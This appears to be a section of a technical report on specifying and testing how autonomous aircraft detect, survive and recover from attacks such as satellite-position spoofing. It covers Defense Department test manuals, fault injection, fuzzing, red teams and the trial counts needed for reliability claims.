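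Speed is, if anything, a reason to have this kind of rule. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo of 30 September 2026 that assigns a small central office to try out a new way to buy autonomous systems, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding. A programme that has only months will not write recovery requirements from scratch, but it could fill in a short standard list. Adding the abilities later is harder, and the Department of Defense's guidebook lists safety monitors added after initial development among the things that make safety more difficult.

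A programme in a hurry could still set lenient targets, such as five minutes to detect spoofing. Independent testers or the service's own reviewers would have to challenge them, and the cuts to the test office make that less likely. Even so, a lenient target is easier to challenge than a missing one. The new office has a good opportunity to try the approach on a few programmes before anyone makes it compulsory.

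### The five steps against the documents

The table covers the provisions described above. "Required" means that someone has to build the ability, even if only for a narrow purpose. "To be tested" means that testers have to examine it, whether or not anyone has set a level. The endorsement's row applies only to programmes that still use it. The last column has the most gaps, and its clearest entry comes from a rule for cars.

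| Document | Detect | Diagnose | Fall back | Recover | Restore permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (armed systems only) | Required for AI, in general terms | Silent | Required for attacks | To be tested, as rapid reprogramming | Required only for continuing the same attack |
| Instruction 8500.01 | Required | Silent | Required "whenever possible" | Required "whenever possible" | Silent |
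| Cyber Survivability Endorsement | Required | Silent | Required in earlier versions | Required | Silent |
| Manual 5000.101 | To be tested | Silent | To be tested, with safer modes as an example | To be tested, with earlier software as an example | Silent |
| Manual 5000.99 | To be tested | To be tested, often with people's help | To be tested | To be tested | Silent |
| Manual 5000.103 | To be tested | To be tested | To be tested | To be tested | Silent |
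| 2025 guidebook | Advised | Advised, with few proven techniques | Advised | Advised, in general terms | Silent |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Required | Required, as data for later investigation | Silent | Required of the manufacturer, not the car | Silent |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Required | Silent | Required | Silent | Required |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Required for software changes | Silent | Required | Silent | Required, in that a restart must not create a hazard |

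## Writing requirements and testing them

Testers for the Department of Defense need measurable requirements, but the department mostly leaves each programme to set the numbers. The buyer of the survey aircraft therefore has to turn a requirement such as "shall be cyber resilient" into conditions, limits and tests. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that a password on the datalink meets the requirement.

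### From a vague demand to a testable one

A longer requirement can still be too vague to test. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Sarah Standard, 2025), a presentation from the department's developmental testing office, gives sample requirements for an invented emergency-vehicle network. One is "Maintain mission capability despite system compromises." It does assume that an attacker will get in, but it doesn't specify which compromises the network must withstand, which functions must survive or for how long. Two test teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

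Too much detail causes different problems. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool, the two requirements conflict. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit anything missing from the list. Some teams respond by deleting all but the most general requirements for autonomous behaviour, so the designer has to guess what the system should do.

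Coen and Benn (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition*, describe a more systematic method from the US Marine Corps. Their test unit had noticed that programmes copied the ten attributes of the Cyber Survivability Endorsement into their capability documents but rarely broke them down into specifications for actual parts. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the unit met programme offices and other testers and drafted a guidebook to fill the gap. For each attribute, the guidebook provides:

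- performance specifications, which state a required result but leave the method to the supplier
- ways to verify each one, by inspection, demonstration, analysis or controlled test
- measures of success, without numbers, because the right numbers depend on the mission

One specification requires the system to be able to shed functions that neither the mission nor safety depends on. In the tailored example, the system does this automatically within 5 s of detecting a critical overload or a verified cyberattack. It sheds the functions in the order listed in a table and turns them back on when the load returns to normal.

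This would be a poor requirement for the survey aircraft, although a tester could measure most of it. The 5 s start at detection, so a system that took ten minutes to notice the attack would comply. Changing "within 5 s of detection" to "within 50 s of the start of the attack" would fix this. Waiting for a "verified" attack could use up the time available for turning away. A normal processor load is weak evidence that an intruder has gone, so automatic restoration could return functions to the attacker. Separate conditions for restoring functions would fix that problem.

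One Marine Corps programme used a draft of the guidebook. It selected seven of the ten attributes, adapted 90% of its cyber specifications from the guidebook, and averaged eight verification methods per specification, 82% of them also from the guidebook. This shows that a programme can use the method, and the programme offices reported less confusion about the attributes. Coen and Benn acknowledge that they evaluated a single case at an early stage of development, and nobody has yet observed the effect on cost or on the platform's ability to survive attacks.

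### What the system must never do

Most specifications list what a machine must do. In the Naval Postgraduate School report *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that AI-controlled machines also need negative requirements, which state what the machine must never do. For example, it must not enter a restricted area or continue a mission when its sensors have degraded too far. The report focuses on underwater vehicles, which operators often cannot reach during a mission.

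Each prohibition should trace to a specific hazard or legal limit, which also gives the tester a scenario to try. A separate software component, called a sidecar, blocks any action that would break a prohibition. Fasano and Silva suggest assigning the sidecar to a different contractor, because a team rewarded for mission performance has a reason to loosen the prohibitions. Testers check the mission software against the same prohibitions after every update, so the AI can change often without changes to the prohibitions.

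The report applies this framework only to an imagined programme, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Its idea of independence is also too weak for a system under attack, because it allows the sidecar to run on the same computer as the mission software if a different organisation is responsible for the sidecar. The survey aircraft's prohibitions belong on the flight computer.

To find the prohibitions, engineers can use a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It examines each control action for four kinds of error. For the turn away from the forbidden zone, these would be:

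- the turn never happens
- it happens when it should not, for example towards another aircraft
- it happens too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or continues too long

The Department of Defense guidebook reports that experts applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre for handing control from the software to a human might itself be unsafe.

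"The aircraft shall never enter the forbidden zone" can't be tested as written, because no number of successful flights proves "never". A better version would be: "The aircraft's true position, measured from the ground, shall stay outside the zone during any attack on a single position source, and regardless of the course the mission computer commands." The supplier can design for these conditions, and the tester can try to reproduce them. The wording also makes clear that the guarantee doesn't cover simultaneous attacks on two sources.

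The buyer has to rank prohibitions because they can conflict. For example, an aircraft with a failing battery may have to choose between crossing a prohibited zone and landing in an occupied field. Because an aircraft that never takes off obeys every prohibition, the buyer also needs to specify which functions must survive.

### Five requirements for the survey aircraft

This model set has one requirement for each step of the response. The limits come from the earlier calculations for a survey line 100 m from the zone.

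| Step | Condition | Limit | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A spoofer shifts the reported position at 0.5 to 4 m/s, so that the aircraft drifts towards the zone | An alarm within 190 s at 0.5 m/s, 40 s at 2 m/s and 15 s at 4 m/s, with at most one false alarm per 20 flight hours | Time from the first false position to the alarm, and false alarms per hour | Spoofing at random rates, times and places, and a replay of 1,000 hours of normal flight |
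| Diagnose | The receiver, the camera or the inertial unit reports a false sideways speed | The aircraft identifies the right source before the same deadline, or reports that it cannot tell | Shares of right, wrong and undetermined answers | False readings from each source in turn, over land and over water |
| Fall back | An alarm sounds, or the mission computer commands the worst course the flight computer allows | Degraded mode within 2 s, a heading away from the zone within another 8 s, and no crossing | Both times, and the smallest true distance from the zone | Simulation with the real flight computer, for every combination of failed evidence that leaves the inertial unit working |
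| Recover | The aircraft has stopped using the receiver, or an intruder has altered the mission computer's software | A position error of at most 20 m one minute after the alarm, and a mission computer restart from the protected copy within 5 s | Position error against a ground tracker, restart time and any interruption in flight control | Spoofing that starts well before the alarm, and altered mission software in flight |
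| Restore permissions | The aircraft has lost permission to fly near the zone | Permission returns only after 6 s without an alarm and a landmark check, and ends after 50 s without another landmark | Permission state at every moment of the test | Spoofing in pulses of varied length, and a constant 64 m position error |

The limits depend on one another. If a supplier's system takes 4 s to enter the degraded mode instead of 2 s, the aircraft has to raise its alarm 2 s sooner. The buyer could allow this trade-off by also setting a limit on the total time from the start of the attack to the completed turn.

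The first row rules out the simpler detector setting, so the supplier has to use the more sensitive one (b = 0.25, h = 18) with a well-calibrated camera. If a buyer finds this too expensive, moving the survey line further from the zone and recalculating the limits is better than leaving the slow attack out of the requirement.

Every row needs a record of what really happened, from equipment that the attack does not affect.

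### Fault injection and simulation

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault, for example by freezing a gyroscope reading or switching off the receiver. Because they know exactly when the fault started, they can measure how long the system takes to detect it. They can also repeat the test after a repair, but they learn only about the faults they thought to inject.

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. *Avis* (2021) tested drone software by making sensors fail, often as the drone changed flight modes, and found ten previously unknown bugs, six in the ArduPilot autopilot and four in PX4. In one case, the inertial unit failed during landing and triggered a fail-safe that ended in a crash. To prevent this, the fail-safe would have needed to check whether the drone could carry it out. Testers should therefore inject faults into the survey aircraft during take-off,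 turns and landing as well as in level flight.

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft and world. The computer receives artificial sensor readings and sends real commands, which the simulator turns into motion. This shows whether the software meets its deadlines on the processor used in flight, without risking injury if it fails. A full set of 299 runs of the slowest attack, at 200 s each, takes about 17 hours.

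Simulation also lets testers examine combinations of failures. The survey aircraft's mode table has six kinds of evidence that can fail, and there are 1,956 different orders in which one or more of them can do so. At five minutes per sequence, one simulator could run them all in a week, although that would cover only one choice of timing for each.

Siil (2021), in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, built a testbed that simulates system-level faults and attacks so that testing can start early in development. Simulation is particularly useful for underwater vehicles, which are hard to observe and recover, but the results depend on what the simulator includes. If a simulated camera always shows sharp fields, testing will never reveal the problem over calm water. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that testers overestimate a system when its simulated inputs lack realistic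 noise and delays.

Flight tests are still necessary. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), which examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, notes that some show symptoms only during flight. A few dozen real flights can also show whether the simulator predicts detection times and turning distances correctly, whereas more simulated runs would only repeat any error in its predictions.

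### Fuzzing the fail-safe logic

Fuzzing automatically gives a program many unusual inputs until something goes wrong. Random inputs seldom reach the rare situations in which fail-safes operate, so *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) guides the search with written rules. One rule is that a vehicle must enter its fail-safe mode when the engine is hotter than 100 °C. PGFUZZ measures how close the vehicle is to breaking a rule and favours inputs that bring it closer. It also identifies which commands, settings and environmental conditions can affect each rule, and concentrates on those.

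*PGFUZZ* used 56 rules to find 156 previously unknown bugs in three control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. The developers had acknowledged 106 of them by the time of publication. This was strong evidence that ordinary testing had missed many bugs, but the count doesn't show how many remained. Somebody also has to write the rules, which is another reason to make requirements precise. For example, the survey aircraft's fallback requirement could become a rule that the trusted controller must be in command before the aircraft comes within 44 m of the zone.

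More recent work has found errors in the recovery functions themselves. PX4 checks an uploaded mission against its no-fly zones, but *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) found that it did not consistently check a home position that the operator changed during the flight. If the new position was inside a no-fly zone, an automatic return home could fly the drone into that zone. Testing the return function with the original home position would not reveal this error.

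Two fallbacks that work correctly alone can also fail when combined. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes drones on which both the autopilot and the application controlling it may have fail-safes. Suppose the survey aircraft's mission computer responds to a lost datalink by flying the shortest route home, which crosses the forbidden zone, and the flight computer turns the aircraft away from the zone. If the mission computer then retries the route, the aircraft could go back and forth until its battery runs out.

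Testers should read the code as well as the manual to find out which modes exist. According to *Glitch in the Sky*, PX4's fail-safe logic includes fallback modes that its documentation does not mention. By default, PX4 first holds to give a pilot time to intervene, then returns, lands or takes another final action. Any such wait counts against the survey aircraft's 10 s for switching and turning.

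Fuzzing can prove that a flaw exists, because it produces an input that anyone can rerun. If a week of fuzzing finds nothing, the flaws may be gone, or the rules and inputs may not cover them.

### Live attack by a red team

A red team adds people who can change their plan when something fails. They may notice things nobody would have written as a rule, such as an open maintenance port or the aircraft always returning by the same route. They can also combine methods, for example by jamming the datalink to trigger a fallback and then attacking the fallback.

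A successful attack is clear evidence of a weakness, but an unsuccessful one is hard to interpret because the team may have had too little time, skill or access. The Department of Defense guidebook lists assumptions about the adversary as a limit of this kind of testing, because they may not match real threats. A useful report therefore includes how many days the team worked, which documents and equipment it had, what it tried and how far each attempt got. In the HACMS programme, the attackers had the source code and design documents, so their failure was much more informative than a failed one-day attempt by outsiders would have been.

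The red team for the survey aircraft should know the detector's thresholds and the mode table, because an attacker might learn both from a stolen aircraft, and a defence that depends on their secrecy may not work for long. Transmitting false satellite signals outdoors can affect other people's receivers, so the team has to do much of this work in a shielded room or through a cable. It can test the receiver and the software this way, but not how easily someone could aim a transmitter at a moving aircraft.

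### What to measure

Six measures cover the five steps: detection delay, false alarms per hour, time to a safe mode, functions kept, recovery time and the permission state throughout the attack. Testers should read them from one continuous record. An invented test with a 2 m/s drift might produce this one:

| Time from start of attack | Event | Permission to fly near the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Spoofing starts | Active |
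| 11 s | The alarm sounds | Withdrawn |
| 13 s | The aircraft enters its degraded mode | Withdrawn |
| 21 s | The aircraft has turned away, 42 m closer to the zone | Withdrawn |
| 60 s | Spoofing stops | Withdrawn |
| 66 s | Six seconds have passed without an alarm | Withdrawn |
| 95 s | The camera recognises a landmark | Active |
| 145 s | No new landmark for 50 s | Withdrawn |

The detection delay is 11 s, and the aircraft reaches a safe heading 10 s later. Plotting the last column against time shows whether the permission ever returned without the evidence required for it. If the permission had returned at 66 s, the aircraft would have failed the fifth requirement.

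"Time to a safe mode" should end when the aircraft is physically safe, because a display can change to "degraded" while the aircraft is still flying towards the zone. "Recovery time" also needs a definite end, for example when the position error has stayed below 20 m for a minute.

The functions a system keeps can be measured as a share of its normal work. For example, an aircraft that loses only the 12 minutes it would have spent beside the zone during an hour's flight keeps 80%. Without this measure, a supplier whose aircraft lands at every alarm could look the safest.

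An average isn't enough for any of the time limits. If 59 attacks take 10 s to detect and one takes 300 s, the average is about 15 s, well within a 40 s limit. The report should give the slowest result and the share that missed the deadline, counting any attack the aircraft never detected as a miss.

### How many trials are enough

If an aircraft succeeds in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all n of them with probability Rⁿ. For R = 0.95,

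0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An aircraft with a reliability of only 95% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If an aircraft completes all 59, the tester can claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Claiming 99% reliability requires 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 0.05. Claiming 99.9% requires 2,995, and each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials.

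These tests are hard on a supplier whose product is only slightly better than the requirement. The survey aircraft's sensitive detector setting catches about 98% of the slowest attacks in time, which is better than 95%, but it would pass the 59-trial test only 30% of the time. The tester can allow a failure or two in exchange for more trials:

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 98% reliable system passes | Chance that a 99.9% reliable system passes |
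|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 59 | 30% | 94% |
| 95% | 1 | 93 | 44% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 2 | 124 | 55% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 0 | 299 | 0.2% | 74% |

The buyer has to set the number of trials and permitted failures before the test, because a supplier that can start again after each failure will pass eventually.

Testing the false alarm rate requires hours of normal flight instead of trials. An aircraft at the limit of one false alarm per 20 hours would average 50 in 1,000 hours. If passing requires 38 or fewer, that aircraft has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with the expected rate of one per 32 hours has about a 90% chance. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day could record 1,000 hours in two days, but the recordings should also cover other seasons and landscapes.

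All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions resemble those in service. Running one simulation 59 times with the same wind, place and starting time amounts to a single trial, and 59 flights over farmland provide little evidence of how the system performs over snow.

### Why the numbers do not hold for an attacker

If testers draw faults and conditions at random from those the aircraft will meet, the share of failures in the test is a fair estimate of the share in service. This estimate does not hold for attacks, because an attacker looks for the case that works and then uses it every time.

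Suppose an attack on the survey aircraft succeeds only if it starts within a particular 30 s of a one-hour flight, perhaps during the second half of a lake crossing. A test with 59 random starting times has a 61% chance of missing those 30 s, and a test with 299 has an 8% chance. If the test misses them, the aircraft passes. The reliability figure may be correct for faults, because only 0.8% of random starting times cause trouble, but an attacker with a map can time the attack to succeed on every flight.

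More random trials are an inefficient remedy. The buyer needs an argument that limits the harm from every attack within a stated set of assumptions, whether or not anyone has tested that particular attack. For spoofing of the survey aircraft's receiver, it could go like this:

1. With the sensitive detector setting, and ignoring noise, an attacker who avoids the alarm can add at most 18 + 0.25t metres of error in t seconds.
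2. The aircraft confirms its position against a landmark at least every 50 s, so the hidden error stays below 31 m.
3. On a line 100 m from the zone, the aircraft is therefore always at least 69 m away when no alarm has sounded.
4. The trusted controller needs at most 44 m to turn away.

The first three steps hold for any timing and any pattern of false positions. Random trials can test much of the fourth step, because turning distance depends mainly on wind, weight and wear. The argument's assumptions are also explicit: the camera and the inertial unit report correctly, the landmark is genuine, and the flight computer runs the approved software. The first assumption fails over calm water.

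Testers can then concentrate on breaking the assumptions. A search program can look for the attack that brings the aircraft closest to the zone, rather than sampling attacks at random, and testers can report the smallest distance it found. The red team can try to deceive the camera or alter the landmark file. The Department of Defense guidebook contrasts formal verification with testing because formal verification aims to cover every possible state. It suits the small programs that compare positions and switch controllers, but it is much harder to apply to the camera's neural network or to the weather.

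Some doubt remains after delivery, because an attacker may find an assumption that nobody wrote down. The guidebook notes that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continued monitoring and red-team attacks on systems in service. If either reveals a new kind of attack, the owner should revise the argument and restrict the affected flights until the aircraft passes testing again.

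### Warning signs for an evaluator

A supplier's test report may contain hundreds of successful runs and still leave out the important ones. An evaluator should look for these signs:

- The supplier tuned the detector on the attacks it used for the test. The results then show how well the detector fits those attacks, not how well it handles others. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a supplier tries 20 settings that are each only 95% reliable, with 59 new trials for each, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes without a failure. An independent team should keep some attacks secret until the supplier has fixed the settings.
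- Nobody tested recovery. Many tests end when the alarm sounds or the vehicle stops. The evaluator should ask for a run that continues until the aircraft has regained its permissions, including one in which the attack resumes halfway through.
- The supplier tested the fallbacks one at a time. For the survey aircraft, this covers only 6 of the 63 combinations in which some evidence has failed. The most important missing tests are those in which one fallback triggers another, or in which the evidence for a fallback fails while it is in progress.
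- The results come from an older version of the software. ExecutiveGov reports that the department's 2026 cyber testing manual covers updates after deployment, and a civilian buyer can write the same duty into a contract. After each update, the supplier should at least repeat the tests of the prohibitions and of every failure it has fixed before. A new camera mount or a retrained network counts as an update.
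- The clock starts at detection, or the report leaves out attacks that the aircraft never detected. Either choice can make a slow detector look fast.
- The attacks were all large and sudden. The report should also include the slowest drift that could still cause harm.
- The contract does not mention the tests. In a 2021 presentation, Standard (2021) included a list of excuses that programmes had given for avoiding cyber tests. One was that the request for proposals did not cover the testing, so the programme could not do it. The time to prevent this is before the buyer asks for bids, when adding the five requirements and their tests costs a few pages.
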